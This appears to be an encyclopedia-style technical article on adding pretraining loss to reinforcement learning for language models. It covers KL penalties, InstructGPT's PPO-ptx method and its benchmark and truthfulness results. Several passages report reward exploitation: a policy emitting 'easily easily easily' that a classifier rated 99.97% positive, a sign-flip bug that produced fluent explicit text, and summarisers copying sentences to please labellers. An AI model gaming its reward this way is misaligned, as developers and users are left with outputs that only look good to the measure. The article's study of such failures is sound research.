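# Mixing pretraining loss into reinforcement learning for language models

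## Pretraining, reward training and the KL penalty before 2022

Mixing pretraining loss into reinforcement learning means training a language model to earn a reward for good responses while it continues to predict ordinary text, as in pretraining. OpenAI introduced the mix with InstructGPT in 2022. It addresses two problems with training on a reward alone. First, the model can get worse at tasks the reward doesn't measure, such as translation or answering factual questions. Researchers call the performance lost on other tasks when a model is trained to follow human preferences the *alignment tax*. Second, the model can raise the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. This is called *reward exploitation*, reward hacking or, where the reward comes from a learned model, overoptimisation.

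### From text prediction to a reward

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so that real text becomes more probable. The *pretraining loss* is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each next token of ordinary text:

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

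Here $x$ is a passage of $T$ tokens from the pretraining corpus and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 1/100. This is called self-supervised learning because the targets come from the text itself, so nobody has to label the data. OpenAI trained its first GPT model this way on more than 7,000 unpublished books, as Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues reported in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018).

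*Supervised fine-tuning* applies the same formula to different data. The developer collects prompts $x$ with responses $y$ that people wrote or selected, and lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on those pairs. The model learns to imitate both good and bad responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, objected that this loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms.

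Their alternative was to train on judgements of quality. They showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the answer. If $y_w$ is the summary that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores amount to a prediction of 50%, and a lead of two points to one of 88%. The reward model then stands in for human judgement, since no one can ask a person about each of the millions of responses that training produces.

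The reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgement, partly because it learns from noisy labels. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual consequence: optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises its score but does not necessarily improve the true quality of the responses.

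Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and raises the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

The responses $y$ come from the policy itself, not from a file of answers. Training on samples that the current policy has just produced is called *on-policy* training. The standard algorithm in this period was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO samples a batch of responses from the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, estimates for each token an advantage $A_t$ (how much better the result was than expected), and maximises

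$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(u_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(u_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Once a token's probability has moved by more than the fraction $\epsilon$ in the direction set by the sign of the advantage, moving it further does not increase the clipped objective. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes the clip as a heuristic limit on the change between successive policies.

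At each update, PPO restrains the policy relative to a recent version of itself, but many small updates can still take it far from the initial model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) points out that this restraint slows the drift but does not bound it.

### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

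$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It averages over outcomes drawn from $P$, the distribution written first, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes its value.

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the *reference model*, a frozen earlier model from which developers measure the policy's distance. *Reverse KL* is $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, an average over the policy's own samples. *Forward KL* is $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, an average over samples from the reference model, or from a body of data that takes its place. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. If the reference model gives each of them 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01, then

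$$\text{reverse} = 0.99 \ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64, \qquad \text{forward} = 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

Two more cases help to show the pattern.

| Reference model (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

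In the first two rows, the policy almost never gives response B, which the reference model gave half the time. Reverse KL is nearly the same in both rows and can never exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however rare B becomes, while forward KL grows without limit. In the last row, the policy has started giving a response that the reference model almost never gave, and reverse KL is larger than forward KL. A penalty on reverse KL therefore mostly discourages a policy from producing responses the reference model would not have produced, and does much less to stop it from forgetting responses the reference model could produce.

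Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL divergence from the data's distribution to the policy. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert shows that this divergence equals the supervised loss plus a constant that training cannot change. The same derivation applies to the pretraining loss, with ordinary text in place of chosen answers.

### The KL penalty

A penalty on distance from a frozen model is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) pretrained a recurrent network to predict the next note of a melody, then trained it by reinforcement learning with rewards based on music theory. They penalized the policy's KL divergence from a frozen copy of the pretrained network because hand-written rewards are often incomplete, and because in earlier work reinforcement learning had overwritten what a network had learned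 from data.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, followed that design with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, in a version with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue passages from novels in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The policy did not train on the reward model's score $r$ alone but on

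$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the *KL penalty*. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is $\beta$ times the reverse KL. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the charge splits into one piece per token, a sum that Jaques and colleagues had already written out:

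$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \left[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.05, the KL penalty for that token is $\beta \ln 10$, or 0.23 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the penalty is negative and adds a small amount to the reward. The reward model instead gives one score for the whole response.

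Choosing $\beta$ turned out to be awkward. Runs that differed only in their random seed could finish at quite different distances from the reference model under the same $\beta$, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed a target distance and let a controller adjust the weight:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_t, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

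$\beta$ rises when the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is above its target and falls when it is below. The clip keeps each change within 2%, so $\beta$ needs about 35 adjustments in the same direction to double. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing. Over a 24-token continuation, 10 nats means that the policy's tokens were about 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, taking the geometric mean. For summaries, the team fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

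Schulman and colleagues had also tried a controller of this sort, with a cruder rule that doubled or halved the penalty's weight. Their penalty had the same name and formula but measured distance from the previous policy instead, and it performed worse than clipping.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested weaker KL penalties. As they let the policy move further from the reference model, reward rose and the text became less natural. With no penalty, the text became incoherent. The reward came from a classifier that judged whether a product review was positive, and the policy learned to respond to quite different passages from novels with the same string of words, including "easily easily easily". The classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% positive. This is a clear case of reward exploitation, although an automatic review classifier is probably easier to fool than a reward model that people keep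 correcting.

A variant of the same test helps to explain what the penalty contributes. The negative of the reverse KL splits into two parts:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is large when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The other part is large when the reference model assigns those responses high probability. Ziegler and colleagues tried an entropy bonus without the other part, and the policy still produced gibberish, though it was somewhat more varied. The KL penalty therefore seems to have prevented gibberish mainly by favoring text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

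A model can still produce fluent text that people don't want. In one run, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the worst-rated content while still keeping it close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon produced only explicit text in good English.

The summarization model trained with the KL penalty on 60,000 human judgements copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The copies were mostly accurate (26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news in the researchers' own check),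 so the model had exploited the labellers only in part. A penalty on unnatural text is unlikely to prevent copying, because copied sentences are natural text.

Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty a year later, using the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. They said it preserves variety and keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. According to Lambert, it was still the most popular restraint of this type in 2026. The penalty can miss some of the alignment tax because developers compute it on the policy's responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. If those prompts all ask for summaries, no term in the formula directly measures whether the model can still translate.

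### Likelihood losses beside another objective

A different remedy is to keep the model predicting text while it trains for something else. The idea goes back at least to 2008, when Collobert and Weston used language modelling as an auxiliary task for a network that labelled the roles of words in a sentence. Radford and colleagues did something similar with the first GPT. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on labelled tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and maximised

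$$L_3(C) = L_2(C) + 0.5\, L_1(C)$$

$L_2$ is the log-probability of the correct labels and $L_1$ is the log-probability of the text, both computed over the labelled dataset $C$. The model therefore continued to predict words, but from the task's examples rather than the pretraining books. Radford and colleagues wanted better generalisation on the new task and faster training, not to preserve old abilities.

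The paper's ablation gives the extra term weak support. Across eight tasks, the average score was 74.7 with the term and 75.0 without it. The term helped on the inference tasks and on spotting duplicate questions, but hurt on the other four. The paper takes this to suggest that larger datasets benefit and smaller ones do not, but one of the gains, of 1.6 points, came on a dataset of only 2,490 examples, so the pattern is not consistent.

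Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had a reason much closer to the present subject. They used reinforcement learning to train a news summariser on ROUGE, a score that counts the overlap in words and phrases between a summary and a human-written one. They knew that a system can game ROUGE, raising it without writing anything more readable. Their mixed loss was

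$$L_{\text{mixed}} = w\, L_{\text{rl}} + (1 - w)\, L_{\text{ml}}, \qquad w = 0.9984$$

where $L_{\text{rl}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss and $L_{\text{ml}}$ is the negative log-probability of the human-written summary. The weight looks lopsided because it also corrects for the different sizes of the two losses. Human raters then scored summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

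| Training loss | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE score but the least readable summaries, many of which ended in fragments. The mixed loss scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE but did better on both human ratings. The sample was only 100 articles, but a readability gap of nearly three points is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is early evidence that a likelihood term can limit reward exploitation, at least when the reward is as crude as ROUGE.

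Wu and colleagues had used a similar loss for machine translation in 2016, and *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) adopted it for rewards other than ROUGE. In these summarisation systems, the likelihood term trained the model on curated answers to the same task that the reward scored. This could keep the summaries readable, but it did not directly protect the model's other abilities because it included no text from outside the task. To protect those, the extra text would have to come from the pretraining corpus, as it did in InstructGPT.

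## InstructGPT in 2022: pretraining text mixed into reinforcement learning

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3, its general-purpose language model from 2020, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and reports tests of it on models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

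Training had three stages. About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model to predict the rankings. In the last stage, the team used PPO to train the policy against that reward model on 31,000 prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted to an earlier version of InstructGPT. Stiennon and colleagues had used the same stages only for summarization, while InstructGPT's prompts could cover almost any task, though over 96% were in English.

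Labellers much preferred the responses of models trained by reinforcement learning with only a KL penalty to those of GPT-3, but the new models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. This drop in performance is called an alignment tax. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), noted that people are less likely to adopt an alignment method that makes models worse at tasks they value. Ouyang and colleagues added that, for future systems, a high alignment tax would give developers an incentive to leave a very capable model unaligned.

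The drop in scores on public tests probably mattered little to OpenAI's customers at the time, because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The tests are more useful as a sample of abilities that the 31,000 training prompts rarely exercised.

### The objective

The team's remedy was to add a third term to the reward and the KL penalty. If $z$ stands for a passage of ordinary text, to keep it apart from a prompt $x$, then Equation 2 of Ouyang and colleagues says that training maximises

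$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

The first term, $r(x, y)$, is the reward model's score for a response. The team shifted the scale so that the contractors' own answers average zero. A positive score therefore means that a response scored above the average for those answers.

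The second term is the KL penalty of Ziegler and colleagues. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervised model from which reinforcement learning starts. With $\beta$ at 0.02, a response loses one point of reward when its log-probability is 50 nats higher under the policy than under the reference model. For a response of 100 tokens, that means each token is on average about 1.65 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The penalty is fairly weak, so the policy can move far from its starting point if doing so earns reward.

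The third term is the *pretraining mix*. It is the log-probability that the policy assigns to a passage from $D_{\text{pre}}$, the dataset OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. This is the pretraining loss with the sign flipped, except that the equation leaves out the division by the passage's length, so maximising the term lowers that loss. The term uses no text generated by the policy and no score from the reward model. Its weight, $\gamma$, was 27.8.

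Ouyang and colleagues call the full method *PPO-ptx*. They call the version with $\gamma$ set to zero PPO, although it still includes the KL penalty. Comparing the two therefore tests the effect of adding pretraining text to a run that already has a KL penalty. The added term measures the policy on text from across GPT-3's training data, not only on its answers to customers' prompts.

OpenAI added the KL penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model" and the pretraining term to repair scores on public tests. Lambert describes the pretraining term as a way to keep the text coherent. That is a reasonable effect to expect, but the problem OpenAI reported was lower test scores.

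### One training step

The appendix of Ouyang and colleagues gives enough detail to follow a single pass through the algorithm:

1. Take a batch of 512 customer prompts and sample one response to each from the current policy. The sampling temperature is 1, so tokens appear with exactly the probabilities that the policy gives them.
2. Score each response with the reward model, and charge each token for its part of the KL penalty.
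3. Use a value network, a second 6B model that starts as a copy of the reward model, to supply the expected reward from which PPO computes its advantages.
4. Split the batch at random into eight minibatches of 64 responses. For the first minibatch, compute the gradient of PPO's clipped objective, with the clip $\epsilon$ at 0.2.
5. Draw pretraining passages, eight for every response and so 512 for the minibatch. Compute the gradient of their log-probability and multiply it by $\gamma$.
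6. Add the two gradients and update the policy's parameters. Repeat for the other seven minibatches, then sample new responses.

The direction of each update is therefore

$$g = g_{\text{PPO}} + \gamma\, g_{\text{pre}}$$

where $g_{\text{PPO}}$ already contains the effect of the KL penalty, because the penalty is part of the reward. The pretraining gradient doesn't pass through the reward, the value network or the clip. It is the same kind of gradient that trained GPT-3 in the first place.

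The pretraining and reinforcement learning gradients have different natural sizes, and the weight $\gamma = 27.8$ has to make up for the difference, so its size alone doesn't show that pretraining dominates the run. The team also used the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. A larger $\gamma$ therefore mostly increases the share of the update that comes from pretraining text, and has much less effect on how far the parameters move.

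A run had 500 batches and 4,000 updates, for a total of 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one response. Each of the 31,000 prompts appeared about eight times, and the policy also trained on about two million pretraining passages.

The ratio of eight passages to one response was a compromise. Ouyang and colleagues also tried other ratios while holding $\gamma$ constant, so that extra passages made the pretraining gradient less noisy without giving it more weight. With four passages per response, the pretraining loss often rose throughout training, so the policy was getting worse at predicting ordinary text despite training on it at every step. With 32 passages, human ratings were better in preliminary runs, but training took a few times as long. Eight passages doubled the training time compared with training without pretraining text.

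Doubling the time added little to the total computation, because reinforcement learning was a small part of it. Training the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of work at $10^{15}$ operations a second.) Supervised fine-tuning at the same size took 4.9. Mixing in pretraining text would increase total computation proportionally more for a developer that devotes a larger share of its computing to reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, lists the pretraining term among tools that mostly served to stabilise one setup and then disappeared from the next generation of models.

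The team also used pretraining text earlier, in the supervised stage. They trained the models that reinforcement learning would start from for two epochs (passes through the data) on a mix of the contractors' answers and 10% pretraining text. They had compared shares of 0%, 10% and 50%, with one epoch and with two. The 10% share did better in human ratings after PPO, although the team noted that the results didn't seem very sensitive to the choice.

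PPO and PPO-ptx both started from models produced by the same supervised recipe, which included some pretraining text. The PPO models still had lower test scores, so training on that text shortly before reinforcement learning wasn't enough to prevent the decline.

### What the mix restored

Four of the public tests show most clearly how much reinforcement learning lowered scores and how much mixing in pretraining text raised them again. SQuADv2 has questions about a paragraph, some of which the paragraph doesn't answer. DROP has questions that need a little arithmetic or comparison, such as which age group in a town was the second largest. Both are scored with F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and the score is the share of correct choices.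 The French-to-English translation test is scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

The table gives the scores that Ouyang and colleagues report for the 175B models when the prompt includes a few solved examples (*few-shot* testing).

| Test, 175B few-shot | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
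| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

PPO lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2, and mixing in pretraining text recovered all of them. On DROP and translation, it recovered about three-quarters of the lost points. On HellaSwag, the PPO-ptx model did better than GPT-3, perhaps because choosing a likely continuation is close to what the pretraining loss trains a model to do.

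The "supervised only" column shows a separate baseline trained for 16 epochs on the contractors' answers, not the two-epoch model from which PPO started. It still suggests that imitating human answers does limited harm to these abilities, except on HellaSwag, and that most of the damage on the other tests came during reinforcement learning.

The team tuned $\gamma$ on SQuADv2 and DROP, so the results on those two datasets may slightly overstate the method's benefit. HellaSwag, translation and QuAC, a test of conversational question answering, are better evidence because the team didn't tune $\gamma$ on them. On QuAC, the few-shot scores at 175B were 45.38 for GPT-3, 36.00 for PPO and 46.99 for PPO-ptx.

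The picture is less favourable in *zero-shot* testing, where the prompt contains an instruction and a question but no solved examples.

| Test, zero-shot (F1) | Size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 1.3B | 51.97 | 45.37 | 45.46 |
| SQuADv2 | 6B | 58.66 | 47.42 | 47.23 |
| SQuADv2 | 175B | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP | 1.3B | 17.68 | 14.70 | 14.71 |
| DROP | 6B | 19.96 | 12.34 | 10.64 |
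| DROP | 175B | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

At the two smaller sizes, the mix recovered nothing on either test. At 175B, it recovered most of the decline on SQuADv2 but only about 15% of the decline on DROP. The 1.3B model recovered nothing on zero-shot SQuADv2 but almost everything in the few-shot setting, where GPT-3 scored 58.86, PPO 48.11 and PPO-ptx 58.33.

A model that can answer the questions after seeing a few examples probably hasn't lost the ability to read a paragraph. One possible explanation for its low zero-shot score is the form of its answers. F1 compares the response with a very short target such as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to reply in helpful sentences loses points for the extra words. Solved examples show the model that it should answer with a bare phrase. The supervised baseline fits this explanation, since its zero-shot score on DROP at 175B was only 15.79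 while its few-shot score matched GPT-3's. If this is right, part of what Ouyang and colleagues measured as an alignment tax was a change of style, and there is little reason to expect pretraining text to reverse it.

Ouyang and colleagues report that mixing in pretraining text did not change labellers' preferences much. Labellers chose the 175B PPO-ptx model's responses over GPT-3's 85% of the time, and over those of GPT-3 given a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. The only apparent drawback was that the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

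OpenAI noted that the InstructGPT models on its commercial interface were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback but with a "slightly different training method". Customers therefore may not have used the models in these tests.

### The return of the base model's faults

Pretraining text contains errors, prejudice and abuse along with useful knowledge, and the third term rewards the policy for predicting all of it. The problem is clearest on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that includes many common misconceptions. The scores below are the share of answers judged true by a model trained for that purpose, with six sample questions and answers in the prompt.

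| Size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.297 |
| 6B | 0.220 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| 175B | 0.284 | 0.755 | 0.712 |

At 1.3B, PPO made the model much more truthful by this measure, but mixing in pretraining text erased the whole gain. The 6B model kept about 70% of its gain and the 175B model about 90%. The largest model also lost much of its gain when the team added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With that prompt, 94% of the 175B PPO model's answers were true, against 61% for PPO-ptx and 44% for GPT-3.

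These figures exaggerate how much PPO helped. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out this flaw in the automatic scoring. When people rated the answers instead, the improvements were small but significant, and the 1.3B PPO-ptx model was still an exception, slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. The size of the reversal is therefore uncertain, but its direction at 1.3B is the same under automatic and human scoring. In an earlier version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the NeurIPS version they wrote only "more often".

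The likely mechanism is that reinforcement learning trained the policy to avoid some popular falsehoods, while the pretraining gradient raised their probability. Web pages repeat these falsehoods, so a model that predicts web pages well will give them high probability. A larger model may be better able to predict a myth in the middle of a web page and still reject it in an answer to a user.

Other safety tests in the same results fit this account. RealToxicityPrompts measures how abusive a model's text is when it continues the start of a sentence. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs use pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a pronoun or a name, and measure how evenly the model divides its probability between them. When the prompt contained no instruction, the PPO-ptx models scored within 0.01 of GPT-3 on all three tests at every size. On CrowS-Pairs at 175B, for example, the evenness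 score (an entropy, where 1 is a perfectly even split) was 0.410 for GPT-3, 0.326 for PPO and 0.413 for PPO-ptx.

With an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, however, the 175B PPO-ptx model scored 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs, much closer to PPO's 0.270 than to GPT-3's 0.362. A sentence with no instruction looks like a line from the pretraining corpus, and on such text, mixing in pretraining text seems to have returned the policy almost exactly to the base model. When the text contained an instruction, the effects of reinforcement learning largely remained. That would also help explain why labellers, who saw responses to instructions, noticed so little difference.

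Mixing in pretraining text moved the model back toward the base model's behavior, whether that behavior was better or worse than PPO's. In the bias tests, a more even split means less bias, so by that standard the mix undid a harm that PPO had caused on uninstructed text. On toxicity, it undid a small improvement at the two smaller sizes. At 1.3B, the score was 0.228 for GPT-3, 0.213 for PPO and 0.228 for PPO-ptx.

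Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the mix may make undesirable behaviour more likely on some tasks if the pretraining data contains that behaviour. They suggest filtering toxic content out of the passages used in the mix, or adding synthetic instructions to them. A filter could plausibly catch abusive language, but the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for would be harder to remove because they look like any other factual sentence.

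### Varying the weights

A stronger KL penalty could make the pretraining term unnecessary, and increasing $\beta$ requires no extra data or second gradient. The appendix therefore compares the two remedies, mainly by varying one weight at a time on the 1.3B model.

Ouyang and colleagues first varied $\gamma$. Values of 20 or more reversed the performance losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, though one test was more sensitive to the exact value than the other. The reward on held-out prompts fell as $\gamma$ rose, but they judged the drop minimal at their chosen setting of 27.8. Human ratings hardly depended on the exact value. The same setting seemed to work for models from 1.3B to 175B parameters, which helps developers who can't afford many runs at the largest size.

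They then set $\gamma$ to zero and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. At that setting, each nat of divergence from the reference model subtracts two points from the reward. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the held-out reward fell sharply.

The team also ran the test with GPT-3 itself as the reference model, because keeping the policy close to the usual reference, the supervised model, wouldn't necessarily restore everything GPT-3 could do. The results were similar. A large enough $\beta$ would in principle stop the policy from moving away from its reference on customers' prompts, but that would defeat the purpose of the training. Within the range they tried, they found no value of $\beta$ that protected the two test scores without lowering the reward too much, whereas they did find such a value of $\gamma$.

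"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" concludes that the pretraining data distribution is "critical" for restoring the lost performance. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that, for this model and these two tests, increasing the ordinary KL penalty was no substitute for mixing in pretraining data. Switching from the KL penalty to the pretraining term changes both the text on which training measures the policy and the form of the loss. The reported sweeps don't include a run that penalized divergence from GPT-3 on pretraining passages, which would have separated the effects of these two changes.

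Mixing in pretraining text did not replace the KL penalty either. With pretraining text in the updates, the team varied $\beta$ and asked people to rate the responses from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor when $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and best when it was around 0.01 and 0.02. Each term therefore did something the other had not, although the evidence for the mix comes from test scores and the evidence for the penalty comes from human ratings. Because the team varied one weight while holding the other fixed, the sweeps do not show whether a much larger $\gamma$ could have made up for the missing penalty.

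The pretraining term also made training less sensitive to the learning rate, a benefit its designers hadn't been looking for. They tried learning rates from $2.55 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.55 \times 10^{-5}$ on the 1.3B and 6B models. Without the mix, every run above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$ diverged, meaning that training broke down. A plausible reason is that the pretraining gradient comes from fixed text with known targets, so it is steadier than a gradient estimated from the policy's own samples and a learned reward.

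This benefit slightly complicates the comparison between PPO and PPO-ptx. The team trained models at different learning rates and chose the final ones by human rating, so the two versions may differ in learning rate as well as in the pretraining mix. At 175B, they could try only two rates. A difference in learning rate seems unlikely to account for the 18-point gap on SQuADv2, but it could matter for the smaller gaps.

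Mixing in pretraining text slowed the decline in benchmark scores but did not stop it when training ran longer. The team trained the 1.3B model with the mix for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual length, using three random seeds. On DROP and SQuADv2, the policy started out better than GPT-3, but its scores then declined until they were slightly lower than GPT-3's. This mattered little in practice in 2022, because the team found no benefit from training the 1.3B model beyond 256,000 episodes, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to train for much longer.

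It is hard to judge from this work alone how far these results generalise. One laboratory ran all the experiments on its own models and its own customers' prompts, and it did most of the sweeps on a model less than a hundredth the size of its largest. Results at one model size may not hold at another, since in the zero-shot tests the mix did not help on SQuADv2 at 1.3B or 6B but helped a great deal at 175B. The case for the mix rests on a comparison between raising $\beta$ and raising $\gamma$ that used only the smallest model and two tests.

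None of the sweeps measured reward exploitation. That would have required tracking the reward model's score and an independent measure of quality throughout training, and comparing how quickly they diverged with and without the pretraining mix. The closest evidence is that a larger $\gamma$ lowered the held-out reward while human ratings stayed about the same. This could mean that the policy exploited the reward model less, or that it learned slightly less from the reward and the difference was too small for a seven-point scale to detect.

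## text-davinci-003 and whether the mix equals a KL penalty

Ouyang and colleagues tested the pretraining mix on research models, but it is much less clear which commercial models OpenAI trained with it. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it promised a further publication on the method behind the commercial versions. A LessWrong post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, corrected many researchers' assumption that one of these, text-davinci-002, was trained with reinforcement learning. Its author had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

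OpenAI settled the point in late 2022 by publishing a model index for researchers. According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and refers readers to the index. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model samples that people had scored highly. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the January announcement, said that these samples came from a mix of earlier trained models. So text-davinci-002 may have imitated models trained with reinforcement learning without being trained that way itself.

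Neither account of the index mentions pretraining text, and OpenAI has apparently never said publicly whether text-davinci-003 used the mix. The label "PPO" doesn't settle the question, since it can mean either the algorithm or InstructGPT's version without the mix.

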